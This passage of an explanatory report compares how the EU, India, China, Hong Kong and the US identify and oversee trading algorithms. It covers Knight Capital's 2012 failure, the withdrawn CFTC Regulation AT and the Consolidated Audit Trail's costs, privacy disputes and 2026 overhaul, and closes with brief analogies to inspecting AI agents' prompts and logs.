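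One such point is human approval. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a program has already determined an order's price, size or another term, even if a trader approves each order before it is sent, though some firms may argue otherwise. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided the trader does not use an algorithm to carry out the trade.

Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and after every material change. ESMA's briefing counts a change as material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Examples include a new method of setting prices, use in another market, a replacement data feed and retraining a machine-learning component. Small recalibrations may also add up to an untested material change, so firms have to watch for gradual drift. Firms must record, timestamp and approve each material change, but the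 briefing does not say whether the algorithm also needs a new identifier.

Stress tests must show that a firm's systems could process twice its highest volume of the previous six months. Firms must also review and validate their algorithms, strategies and controls every year.

Other controls work before an order reaches the exchange. If a program splits a large order, the firm must check the size of the original order, each smaller order and their running total. A limit on the total would have blocked the duplicate sixth order, which an audit trail could only have helped explain afterwards.

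A regulated firm remains responsible for an algorithm it buys from somebody else. A broker that offers direct electronic access must ensure that its clients comply, even when a client is a regulated firm with the same duties. If the client is not an EU investment firm, the broker is solely responsible. EU regulators can therefore hold a licensed firm to account without supervising every software supplier or foreign client.

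The briefing covers AI mainly through these existing duties. A firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and its compliance staff must understand in general terms how the algorithms work. ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

### A review of the record rules

ESMA consulted on changes to the rules for trade reports and order records but decided in June 2025 to propose none, so the order-record fields stayed the same. Its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) concluded that separate reporting systems were a significant burden and that amending individual rules would not solve the problem. ESMA therefore began a wider review of reporting on securities trades, derivatives and securities lending. It has singled out some fields for relief in that review, but the order-record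 fields are not among them.

That review ended in July 2026 with ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026). ESMA recommended quick reductions in the reporting burden, followed by a longer structural reform, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on the simplification of financial transaction reporting* (2026) explains. Firms that discover errors would have to correct three years of past reports instead of five. Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* adds that supervisors would be discouraged from pursuing mistakes in certain fields of trade reports and securities reference data.

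The structural changes would need new legislation, which was still being negotiated when CMS's *ESMA* (2026), a short note on the report, came out in July. Until lawmakers act, exchanges must keep recording the client and the people or algorithms responsible for each order.

### India: permission before trading

The EU rules are based on the assumption that most algorithms belong to professional firms. In India, many individual investors had begun to trade through programs they bought from software companies or wrote themselves. These programs connect to a broker through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another. A broker receiving orders from a customer's account might not know whether a human or a program had sent them.

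A February 2025 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, requires brokers to obtain the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to retail customers. The exchange issues an identifier for the algorithm, which every order from it must carry. Brokers also need approval to change the algorithm. An Indian exchange therefore knows about such an algorithm before it trades, whereas an EU exchange may first see an algorithm's label in an order.

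Investors who write their own programs must register them through their broker only if the programs exceed a threshold, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders per second. The threshold applies to speed rather than total activity, so a program that sends eight orders every second, or 28,800 an hour, does not need registration, while one that sends twelve orders in one second and then stops does. The exemption spares hobbyists the paperwork, but slow programs can still make mistakes, and many of them can follow the same signal.

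SEBI also classifies algorithms by whether users can see their logic. In a "white box" algorithm, the logic is open and the user could reproduce it, such as one that buys a share whenever its price rises above its 50-day average. The provider of a "black box" algorithm, whose logic is hidden from the user, must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again and prepare a new report.

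This requirement controls hidden logic more strictly than a tag alone would, because someone has to document the basis for the strategy. But disclosure does not make a strategy safe, since thousands of customers who understand the 50-day rule could still send their orders at the same moment.

Software providers have to register with the exchanges, but SEBI treats them as the broker's agents. The broker remains responsible and must handle customers' complaints and monitor the orders that arrive through its API. Customers connect from a fixed network address that the broker has approved, which makes it harder for an unknown program to use the connection. SEBI postponed the rules' start from August 2025 and gave brokers until April 2026 to apply them in full.

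### China and Hong Kong: accounts and investors

China's rules on program trading, in force since October 2024, centre on the account. Investors must file a report and may start trading by program only after the broker or exchange has confirmed it. The report covers the account, the size and source of its funds, the type of strategy, the maximum order rate and the software's name and developer. Investors must update it after significant changes.

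An account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day. Its owner must provide additional information, including the location of the servers and reports of system tests. The daily threshold covers accounts that never trade especially fast but remain active for hours. If two programs share an account, their orders are counted together, but the exchange cannot tell from the account number alone which program sent an order.

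Hong Kong's system identifies investors. Since March 2023, brokers have given each client a number and attached it to the client's orders. They send the exchange a separate file that links the number to the client's name and identity document, much as European brokers do with short codes. A client who uses three brokers has three numbers, but the regulator can connect them through the identity document, which avoids the blue sheets' problem with inconsistent names. The number is the same whether the client types an order or a program generates it.

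### What counts as one algorithm

The five systems attach their identifiers or reports to different things, so "one algorithm" in one country may be several in another, or none.

| System | What the identifier or report covers | When a change matters | Main room for splitting or merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014 | A complete decision path | When the change alters behaviour | A firm may choose its numbering method, but different paths need different numbers |
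| EU | A set of code or a trading strategy | The rules mention versions but do not define them | A firm may label code or strategies, and decides where one ends |
| India | An algorithm as the exchange approved it | Changes need approval, and new black-box logic needs a new registration | The exchange can question how a broker divides its programs |
| China | An account used for program trading | When reported information changes significantly | Several programs can share an account |
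| Hong Kong | An investor at one broker | When the client's details change | Programs have no separate identifier |

A firm might use the same code to trade shares in Paris and futures in Frankfurt. Under the EU regulation of 2017, one label can cover both because the label does not depend on the market. ESMA's 2026 briefing, however, describes an algorithm as specific to its context and possibly tied to particular securities, venues or strategies, so a supervisor reading it might expect two labels. Only the regulation is binding, but the briefing also explains why the difference matters. A program that behaves well in a busy share market may need separate tests before it trades in a thin futures market.

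ESMA found that firms could define strategies too broadly, combining many markets and securities under one, or too narrowly, claiming to have thousands. If there are too few labels, an investigator can find all the orders but cannot separate a faulty strategy from the harmless ones. Having too many can spread a suspicious pattern so thinly that no single label stands out. ESMA acknowledged that supervisors still struggled to link disorderly or abusive trading to a particular strategy when a firm ran several algorithms at once.

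A firm could also make a small change to a program and give it a new label. The EU ban on reusing labels would keep the old and new orders distinct, but the regulator could not tell from the labels that one program had replaced the other. It could still find both sets of orders through the firm's LEI, then ask the firm for its record of changes to connect them.

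## Registering trading programs and inspecting their code: the US dispute, 2010 to 2021

An order's tag is useful mainly after the order has reached the exchange. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule meant to stop harmful orders earlier, at the broker. The CFTC later tried to go further in the futures markets by registering more trading firms and gaining easier access to their code, but it abandoned the attempt in 2020.

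### Limits at the broker

Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identifier. The law firm Cadwalader's summary, *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*, calls this "sponsored access". In the "naked" form, the broker applied no checks before the orders reached the exchange, though the exchange could still tell which broker was responsible for them.

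The market access rule ended this practice. According to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's systems must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appears to be a mistake. If a customer with a $1 million limit has already used $900,000, for example, the broker must reject a further order for $200,000 before it reaches the exchange.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so customers cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The same duties apply when a broker trades with its own money, and EU firms now have similar ones.

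### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

The router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. An old function, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

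In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

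Identifying the responsible firm did not help, because the orders were Knight's own and its senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. They had no automatic way to stop it. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when volumes were high. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

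More detailed labels inside the firm might have shortened the search. The account combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The market access rule was already in force, and Knight paid a $12 million fine in the SEC's first enforcement action under it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. The case exposed a weakness in relying on gatekeepers, because Knight was both the gatekeeper and the source of the faulty orders. Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if the router failed. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when a trading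 desk used test data in the live market, and had fixed that fault without reviewing its controls as a whole.

### Registering the people who design algorithms

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, decided to register developers because it was concerned that people who wrote trading programs might not know the securities rules those programs had to follow. Since January 2017, people at member firms have had to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a strategy for algorithmic trading in shares, or if they supervise that work day to day.

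A lead developer who directs junior programmers must register, but the juniors generally need not. Programs that only forward complete orders to a market are exempt. The register lists people rather than algorithms, and orders don't carry the developer's name, so an investigator still has to ask the firm who designed a particular program. The rule would also have done little to prevent Knight's immediate error, because copying finished code to a server is not design work.

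### Regulation AT

The CFTC had a wider gap in registration, because many firms that traded futures with their own money were not registered with it, although they accounted for a large share of trading. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, proposed to register those that traded by algorithm and had direct electronic access to an exchange. These firms would have to test their algorithms before use, monitor them and set limits on their orders.

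They would also have to maintain a "source code repository" containing every version of the source code (the program text that programmers write) used in live trading. It would record who made each important change, when and why. The proposal put this code under the ordinary rules for business records, which let CFTC and Justice Department officials inspect records on request, without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge. The firms would have kept the code themselves, though some critics thought the CFTC wanted to collect it all in one place.

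The proposal received 54 comment letters, many of them hostile. Some commenters estimated that thousands of firms would have to register as "floor traders", a category Congress had created for individuals who traded in person in the exchanges' pits.

In November 2016 the CFTC issued a revision, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). It limited the new duties to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. The CFTC expected this threshold to cover about 120 firms, including some already registered. Companies under common control would have to add their volumes together, so a group could not avoid registration by splitting 24,000 contracts a day equally between two subsidiaries.

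| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | Principles adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New registrations | Firms trading their own money by algorithm through direct access | Only the largest of these firms | None |
| Who checks orders in advance | Trading firm, broker and exchange | Trading firm or its broker, and the exchange | Exchange |
| Which orders | Algorithmic orders | All electronic orders | All electronic orders |
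| Access to source code | On request | By subpoena or "special call", each approved by the commissioners | No new power, so a subpoena if the firm refuses |
| Regular reporting | Annual reports to exchanges | Annual certificates | Exchanges report significant disruptions |

The revision also added existing log files, which record what a system did and what data it received, to the code and change records that firms would have to keep for five years. The CFTC added them because participants at a public meeting had explained that they would look at log files first after an unexpected trade. Its definition of source code included settings such as order sizes and price limits, because the same program can behave differently under different settings.

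Software from outside suppliers was harder to deal with because many trading firms that used it had never seen the code. The CFTC proposed that these firms obtain certificates from their suppliers and carry out their own checks, but remain responsible for making the code available. Suppliers objected that they did not share their code even with customers.

### The argument over source code

The dispute was mostly about the terms on which officials could inspect code, and less about whether firms should keep it. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, opposed the proposed repository but supported a duty to preserve code and records of changes.

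Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that the agency had long inspected the records of human traders, including commercially sensitive information about their strategies. He concluded in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal* (2016) that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, added that investigators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

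Trading firms replied that code was unlike other business records because a competitor could use it to copy the business. Richard Gorelick, head of the trading firm RGM Advisors, compared code to the formula for Coca-Cola in testimony recorded in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Examining the CFTC's Proposed Rule* (2016). Industry groups also feared theft from government computers. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, who voted against the revision, pointed to the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. The CFTC answered that it could inspect code at a firm's offices or on computers without a network connection, but it did not write those safeguards into the rule.

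The constitutional objections concerned unreasonable searches and due process. *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2016) mainly argues that a special call, unlike a subpoena, would not let the owner contest what officials take, when and how. Giancarlo also disputed that special calls would be quicker, since both methods required a vote by the commissioners.

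That objection weakens the CFTC's case but does not refute it. The CFTC normally used subpoenas to investigate suspected violations, but its market oversight staff might also need to examine accidents in which nobody had broken a rule. Firms can also contest a subpoena, which can cause delay. The special call might therefore have saved time after the vote, but only by removing that protection, which Giancarlo wanted to keep.

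Gorelick also doubted that officials would learn much from the code. RGM was a relatively small firm, yet its trading systems had more than a million lines of code in about ten programming languages, and its staff changed something almost every day. Even someone who understood all the code could not predict how the systems would behave among other traders in a live market. Gorelick thought records of orders, trades and cancellations were usually more useful, but accepted that code might help show a trader's intent in a market abuse case.

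Knight's failure supports part of this argument. Knight's new code worked on seven servers, so an inspector who read only that code would have missed the cause. Investigators also needed the old code, the history of changes and a record of what Knight had installed on each server. A requirement to preserve all of these would have been more useful than a right to inspect the latest version.

### Withdrawal and the exchange principles

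The CFTC never adopted Regulation AT, and in June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected both registering additional classes of traders and accessing source code without a subpoena. The majority noted that the firms concerned held no customers' money, and argued that detailed rules would become outdated as technology changed.

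The CFTC replaced the proposal with three principles for futures exchanges, which it adopted on 8 December 2020 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must also check all electronic orders before execution and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Their rules and checks must be "reasonably designed", and a disruption does not automatically mean that an exchange has broken the law. The principles took effect in January 2021.

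The principles cover orders typed by humans as well as those generated by programs. This answered a fair criticism of the 2015 proposal, since a mistyped order can also disrupt a market. But Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against the principles when the CFTC proposed them, doubted that they would change anything, because the CFTC believed that exchanges already managed most of the risks. He cited an episode in autumn 2019, when message traffic in one interest-rate futures market reportedly increased tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties and began to disconnect repeat offenders. Behnam saw this as evidence that the CFTC should have required message limits in advance, but supporters of the principles could equally cite it as evidence that exchanges can adapt their own rules.

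### Model weights, prompts and logs

Some of these arguments would be stronger for AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who steals them can run the model without repeating the training, so the objection about theft is at least as strong as it was for trading code. That objection does not apply to models whose developers have already published the weights.

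The objection that code reveals little without its data is also stronger for weights. Nobody can read weights as a set of instructions, the way a programmer reads source code. Investigators could run the model again, but to recreate an agent's action they would also need its prompt (the instructions and other text it received), its settings and the responses from any tools it used. Prompts and logs, which are closer to the settings and log files that the CFTC added in 2016, would therefore usually be more useful than weights after an accident.

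They also put customers' privacy at risk. This was a much smaller problem in the trading dispute, because a trading firm's logs mostly concern its own business. An operator that received a subpoena could object to it, but the customer might never hear about it. Outside suppliers are a problem here too, because a company that runs an agent on another firm's model often has the prompts and some of the logs but not the weights.

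Two of the trading industry's arguments apply poorly to AI agents. Gorelick could recommend audit trails instead of code because an exchange records every order it receives, but an agent's actions may be spread across many websites that don't share records. The argument against registering traders also depended on brokers and exchanges checking their orders, and most agents' actions go through no comparable check.

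Massad's argument for equal treatment applies only to some agents. If a human adviser must keep records for inspection, there is a good case for requiring the same of an agent that does the adviser's job. But travellers who book their own flights have no such duty, so the argument gives no reason to inspect the logs of an agent that books flights for them.

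## The US Consolidated Audit Trail: design, cost and retreat, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 the SEC ordered the US stock exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of every order in shares and listed options, because the existing files were scattered and hard to combine. The exchanges took twelve years to finish it. By then it cost several times what the SEC had forecast, and regulators had begun to cut back the personal information it collected.

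### Who reports and what they report

A FINRA subsidiary, not the SEC, operates the CAT. It is a contractor to CAT LLC, a company that the exchanges and FINRA own in equal shares. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for creating and maintaining the database, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017).

Every exchange, and every broker that belongs to an exchange or to FINRA, must report each step in the handling of an order, from its arrival or creation to its execution or cancellation. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* adds that firms have duties concerning clocks, timestamps and the connections they use to send the data.

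The sender and the receiver both report each transfer of an order. If a broker does not report an order it sent to an exchange, the exchange's record of receiving it has no match, so the omission is visible.

The CAT does not cover futures, so the E-mini sale that set off the flash crash would not appear in it. It also has no equivalent of the EU field that identifies the algorithm responsible for an order, so an investigator can find all of a fund's share orders but has to ask the fund or its broker which program produced them.

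### One order, ten records

Suppose a retired teacher asks broker A to buy 500 shares for no more than $20 each. Broker A passes the order to broker B, whose program sends 300 shares to exchange X and 200 to exchange Y. Exchange X fills its part. Exchange Y finds a seller for only 100 shares, and five seconds later the program cancels the rest. In simplified form, the CAT receives these records:

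| Seconds after 10:15 a.m. | Reporter | Event | Codes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | Broker A | Receives order for 500 | A-71, account F-302 |
| 0.140 | Broker A | Routes 500 to broker B | A-71, R-9 |
| 0.142 | Broker B | Accepts 500 | R-9, B-55 |
| 0.180 | Broker B | Routes 300 to exchange X | B-55, R-20 |
| 0.180 | Broker B | Routes 200 to exchange Y | B-55, R-21 |
| 0.181 | Exchange X | Accepts 300 | R-20, X-804 |
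| 0.181 | Exchange Y | Accepts 200 | R-21, Y-377 |
| 0.182 | Exchange X | Executes 300 | X-804 |
| 0.190 | Exchange Y | Executes 100 | Y-377 |
| 5.000 | Exchange Y | Cancels 100 | Y-377 |

Each firm uses its own order number, such as A-71 or B-55. The sending firm also passes a code beginning with R to the receiving firm, so the code appears in both firms' reports. Broker A reports that it sent A-71 under the code R-9, and broker B reports that it received R-9 and numbered the order B-55. The central repository uses R-9 to link the two reports, then traces B-55 to the two exchanges. Another pair of firms may use R-9 on the same day, so the repository also checks that the sender, receiver, date and security match.

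After linking the ten records, the repository gives them all the same number, which the SEC calls the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator who finds the cancelled 100 shares at exchange Y can use this number to find the teacher's original instruction. The electronic blue sheets would have contained only the two purchases.

### Deadlines, corrections and clocks

Brokers must report by 8 a.m. New York time on the next trading day, according to CertFuel's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a guide for people taking brokers' licensing exams. Regulators therefore cannot use the CAT to stop a malfunctioning program or watch a crash as it happens.

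The contractor checks the files and tells firms about errors by midday. If broker B had typed R-8 instead of R-9, neither broker A's routing record nor broker B's arrival record would have a match. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the order to submit corrections. Under the plan's timetable, regulators receive the corrected and linked data on the fifth day. In 2010, SEC staff were still collecting records from different sources weeks after the crash.

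The clock rules for brokers are looser than in Europe. A broker's clock may differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds, or one second if the firm uses it only for events recorded by hand. The 50-millisecond limit is 500 times the EU limit for high-frequency trading, which is 100 microseconds. US exchanges also have a 100-microsecond limit.

For a single order, the links make up for much of the error in the clocks. If broker B's clock were ten milliseconds slow, the table would show broker B accepting the order before broker A had sent it, but an investigator could still use the shared code to work out which came first. Orders from two unrelated customers have no such link, and their brokers' clocks can legally be 100 milliseconds apart. If both orders went to the same exchange, the exchange's more accurate clock would at least show which arrived first.

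### A code for each customer

To find one person's trading at several brokers, regulators need an identifier that is the same at every broker. Social Security numbers were the obvious choice in the United States because brokers already collect them for tax purposes, but a central file of them would have been a target for thieves. In 2020 the SEC therefore allowed the exchanges to replace them with a code, the CAT Customer ID.

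The code comes from two calculations. Suppose the teacher also has an account at broker C. Brokers A and C each put her Social Security number through the same formula and get the same result, say T-5521. They keep the number and send only the result to the CAT. A separate part of the CAT then converts T-5521 into a second code, say 7719, which neither broker knows. The CAT links 7719 to account F-302 at broker A and to her account at broker C.

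The second calculation matters because a Social Security number has only nine digits, which allows at most a billion possibilities. Somebody who knew the first formula could have a computer try them all until one produced T-5521.

With this arrangement, regulators can recognize a fund that appears under different names at four brokers. But two companies in one group may have different codes because they have different tax numbers, so for large groups the SEC still relies on the large trader number.

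### From the rule to full operation

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan on 15 November 2016, more than four years after adopting Rule 613. In January 2017 the exchanges hired Thesys Technologies, a trading-technology company, to build the database. They were supposed to begin reporting that November but started a year late. In early 2019 they ended the contract with Thesys and gave the work to FINRA, which had lost the original competition and already ran the older audit trail, OATS.

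In April 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to begin reporting in five phases. FINRA retired OATS on 1 September 2021, once it was satisfied that brokers were reporting properly to the CAT and that the data were accurate enough. Before then, many brokers had to report the same orders to both systems for more than a year. The exchanges told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the CAT was complete.

The blue sheets are still in use. The SEC had expected the CAT to reduce the need for them by holding customers' details, but later decisions about privacy made the sheets harder to retire.

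### What the database costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, which is still almost three times the estimate.

Much of the increase came from trading activity. The 2016 plan's estimate was 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year over 252 trading days. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 figure is more than ten times the estimate and averages about 610 billion events per trading day.

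Options account for much of this growth. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share at a fixed price before a certain date, and one share may have hundreds of options with different prices and dates. When the share price moves, market makers' programs update their quotes for many of these options at once. The SEC calculates that the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Most of these quotes never lead to a trade, but the database still has to process them.

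The cost of each record is small and has fallen. Dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives roughly $1.60 per million events:

| | Annual cost | Records or events | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's expectation in 2016 | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion | $3.80 |
| First 2025 budget, 2024 volume | $248 million | 154 trillion | $1.60 |
| 2026 budget, 2024 volume | $156 million | 154 trillion | $1.00 |

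These figures are rough, because each of the lower two rows combines a budget with an earlier year's volume. The exchanges also cut the 2025 budget during the year, and CAT LLC's *CAT Financial and Operating Budget* lists revised versions from May and November. Even so, the SEC's forecasting error was mostly in volume. Designers of a similar record for other software would face the same difficulty, since a program can send many more messages at almost no cost to its operator.

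The savings came partly from dropping functions. For example, the SEC no longer requires the CAT to link each order to the public price data from the same moment, although the system must still supply those data separately. A regulator checking whether a broker obtained a fair price must now link the two. According to GRIP, a news service on financial compliance, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency had cut about $92 million from an original 2025 budget of about $249 million. Atkins (2026) told Congress that the savings were due in part to a 2024 change to the plan. In December 2025 the exchanges proposed further cuts, which the law firm Katten, in *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, put at $55 million to $73 million a year.

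### The larger bill at the brokers

The central budget leaves out what brokers and exchanges spend on their own reporting. They have to collect records from their trading systems, convert them to the required format, keep their clocks accurate and correct errors. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the whole industry would spend about $2.4 billion on preparations and $1.7 billion a year after that, with brokers paying most of it.

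The annual figure is about 30 times the SEC's estimate for the central database and almost seven times the first 2025 budget. Some of this money replaced spending on older systems such as OATS, so the extra cost was lower. The figure is also an estimate made before any broker had reported, and the SEC's estimate for the central database was far too low. But the comparison suggests that arguments over the CAT's budget concern the smaller part of its cost. Cutting the central budget by $90 million does little for brokers, who still have to produce the same records every night.

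Supporters can reply that both sums are small relative to the market. The exchange group Cboe, whose figures the SEC cites, puts average US share trading at more than 10 billion shares a day, or about 2.5 trillion a year. If share traders alone had paid, the $248 million would have cost them about one cent per 100 shares, and the industry's $1.7 billion about seven cents. The cost would be larger relative to the value traded in a market where each transaction was worth less or where one purchase involved thousands of messages.

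### The dispute over personal data

The original plan would have put Social Security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses in the same system as the trades. Brokers objected that regulators were forcing them to hand over their customers' details while the exchanges tried to avoid liability if the data was stolen. The agreement that brokers had to sign before reporting limited what the exchanges would owe after a breach. IFLR's *PRIMER* describes how some brokers refused to sign, or withdrew their signatures, to support a challenge by SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers. In a 2020 settlement, the exchanges removed the clause and agreed not to restore it without going through the SEC's public procedure. They later asked the SEC to approve a limit on their liability, and it refused in 2021.

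Other critics worried more about government surveillance than about data theft. The database records the trades of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing, and staff at the SEC and the exchanges can search it without a warrant. GRIP reports that Atkins had called it a step towards "mass surveillance". The American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" in a statement quoted by Randall (2026) in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*.

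The SEC gave way in three steps:

- In March 2020 it exempted Social Security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers.
- In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals, as CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reported.
- In January 2026 it wrote both exemptions into the plan and extended them to foreign individuals and companies. It also allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details they had already stored.

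The customer code remained in place after all three changes. An investigator can still see that customer 7719 placed and cancelled orders through two brokers, but the CAT no longer shows that 7719 is the teacher. To learn her name, the investigator has to ask a broker through the blue sheet system or by email.

This is slower than looking up a name in the database, and the person under investigation may trade in the meantime. It is still a large improvement on 2010, because the investigator can first study a customer's trading across the whole market and then ask one broker about one account. It also limits what a thief could take and makes idle searches for a particular person's trades much harder.

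Records that carry a code instead of a name can still be traced to a person. Somebody who knew that the teacher had bought 500 shares of a small company at 10:15 on a certain day could look for that trade, find her code, 7719, and read the rest of her trading. Randall reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data in 2026 led to more calls to remove retail investors' identifiers altogether. That would affect investigations much more than removing names did, because without a shared code regulators would again have to guess which accounts at different brokers belonged to the same person.

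### Who pays and who decides

From 2012 the exchanges and FINRA paid for the whole system while they argued with brokers about how to share the cost. In September 2023 the SEC approved a funding model, which CAT LLC's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?* summarises. Fees depend on the number of shares in each trade, or an equivalent figure for options. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange each pay a third of the fee.

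The model also let the exchanges recover their third from their members, who are brokers, so the brokers could end up paying all three cents. The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued, and in July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled in their favour. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their whole share and had relied on a 2016 economic analysis although costs had since risen sharply.

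The CAT continued after the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for a new economic analysis. According to PolicyRisk (2025), a service that summarises regulatory notices, the exchanges proposed a revised funding model in September 2025 under which they would agree not to create new fees to pass on their share of the costs. The SEC approved a revised model in March 2026. Eight days later, the American Securities Association and others challenged it in the same court.

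An argument about votes underlies the one over fees. A committee runs CAT LLC, and FINRA and each exchange have one vote apiece on it. There were 27 votes in April 2026, and FINRA complained that four exchange groups, each under common ownership, held 21 of them, more than the two-thirds needed for the most important decisions. A similar plan for public price data gives each group one vote, and a second if it has more than 15% of trading. If each group had only one vote on the CAT committee, the four groups would have four votes out of ten.

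Brokers pay much of the bill but have only an advisory role. The SEC has no vote either, although its rules determine most of what the system must do. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the SEC says this arrangement makes disputes over costs and priorities hard to resolve. The complaint is partly fair, but the exchanges paid the full bill until 2023, which gave them some reason to economise even if they hoped to recover the money. A different committee would also have had to deal with ten times the expected volume.

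### The challenge to the SEC's authority

Another lawsuit, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenges the SEC's power to create the CAT at all. The investors who brought it as a class action in a federal court in Texas argue that Congress never authorised the agency to make the exchanges build and run such a database. They also argue that collecting every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing is an unreasonable search under the US Constitution.

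The SEC relies on its general powers to require records from exchanges and brokers. It has long used them to collect audit trails and blue sheets, but it usually asked for particular records when it needed them. The plaintiffs' case is stronger against a system that collects everything in advance. In February 2026 the court had not yet decided the question, and it granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until 15 July.

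A House spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year included a section that would have effectively halted the CAT. Americans for Financial Reform (2025), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked lawmakers to remove the section and called the CAT the first comprehensive data system of its kind.

The best argument for keeping the CAT is that regulators have no substitute. The SEC says it is now the only source that shows individual orders across all US share and options markets. With OATS gone, the main alternatives are the blue sheets, which leave out orders that never traded, and the exchanges' own data feeds, which do not follow an order from the customer onwards. If the CAT closed, regulators would know less about cancelled orders than they did before it opened, at least until somebody rebuilt the old systems. That is a good reason to keep some kind of order record,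 but it does not settle how much customer data the record should hold or who should run it.

### The proposal of November 2026

Under Atkins, the SEC began a full review of the CAT and asked for public comments in April 2026. In August, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reported that Atkins planned to rescind Rule 613 and was checking whether the agency had the resources to take over the CAT. The SEC formally proposed rescinding the rule on 20 November 2026, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, four days later.

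A new rule, 17a-26, would replace Rule 613. The exchanges would no longer have to maintain a joint system, and they and the brokers would report directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chose. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that they would report substantially the same data as now, while the SEC would own the system and be responsible for running it.

| | Now | Under the proposal |
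|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Exchanges, FINRA and brokers | The same |
| What they report | The life of each order | Substantially the same |
| Who owns the database | Exchanges and FINRA, through CAT LLC | SEC |
| Who decides on its design and budget | A committee of exchanges and FINRA, within SEC rules | SEC, with Congress setting the money available |
| Who pays for the database | Exchanges, FINRA and brokers, through fees on trades | Congress, through the SEC's budget |
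| Brokers' clocks | Within 50 milliseconds, or one second for manual events | The same limits, with checks before the market opens and during the day |

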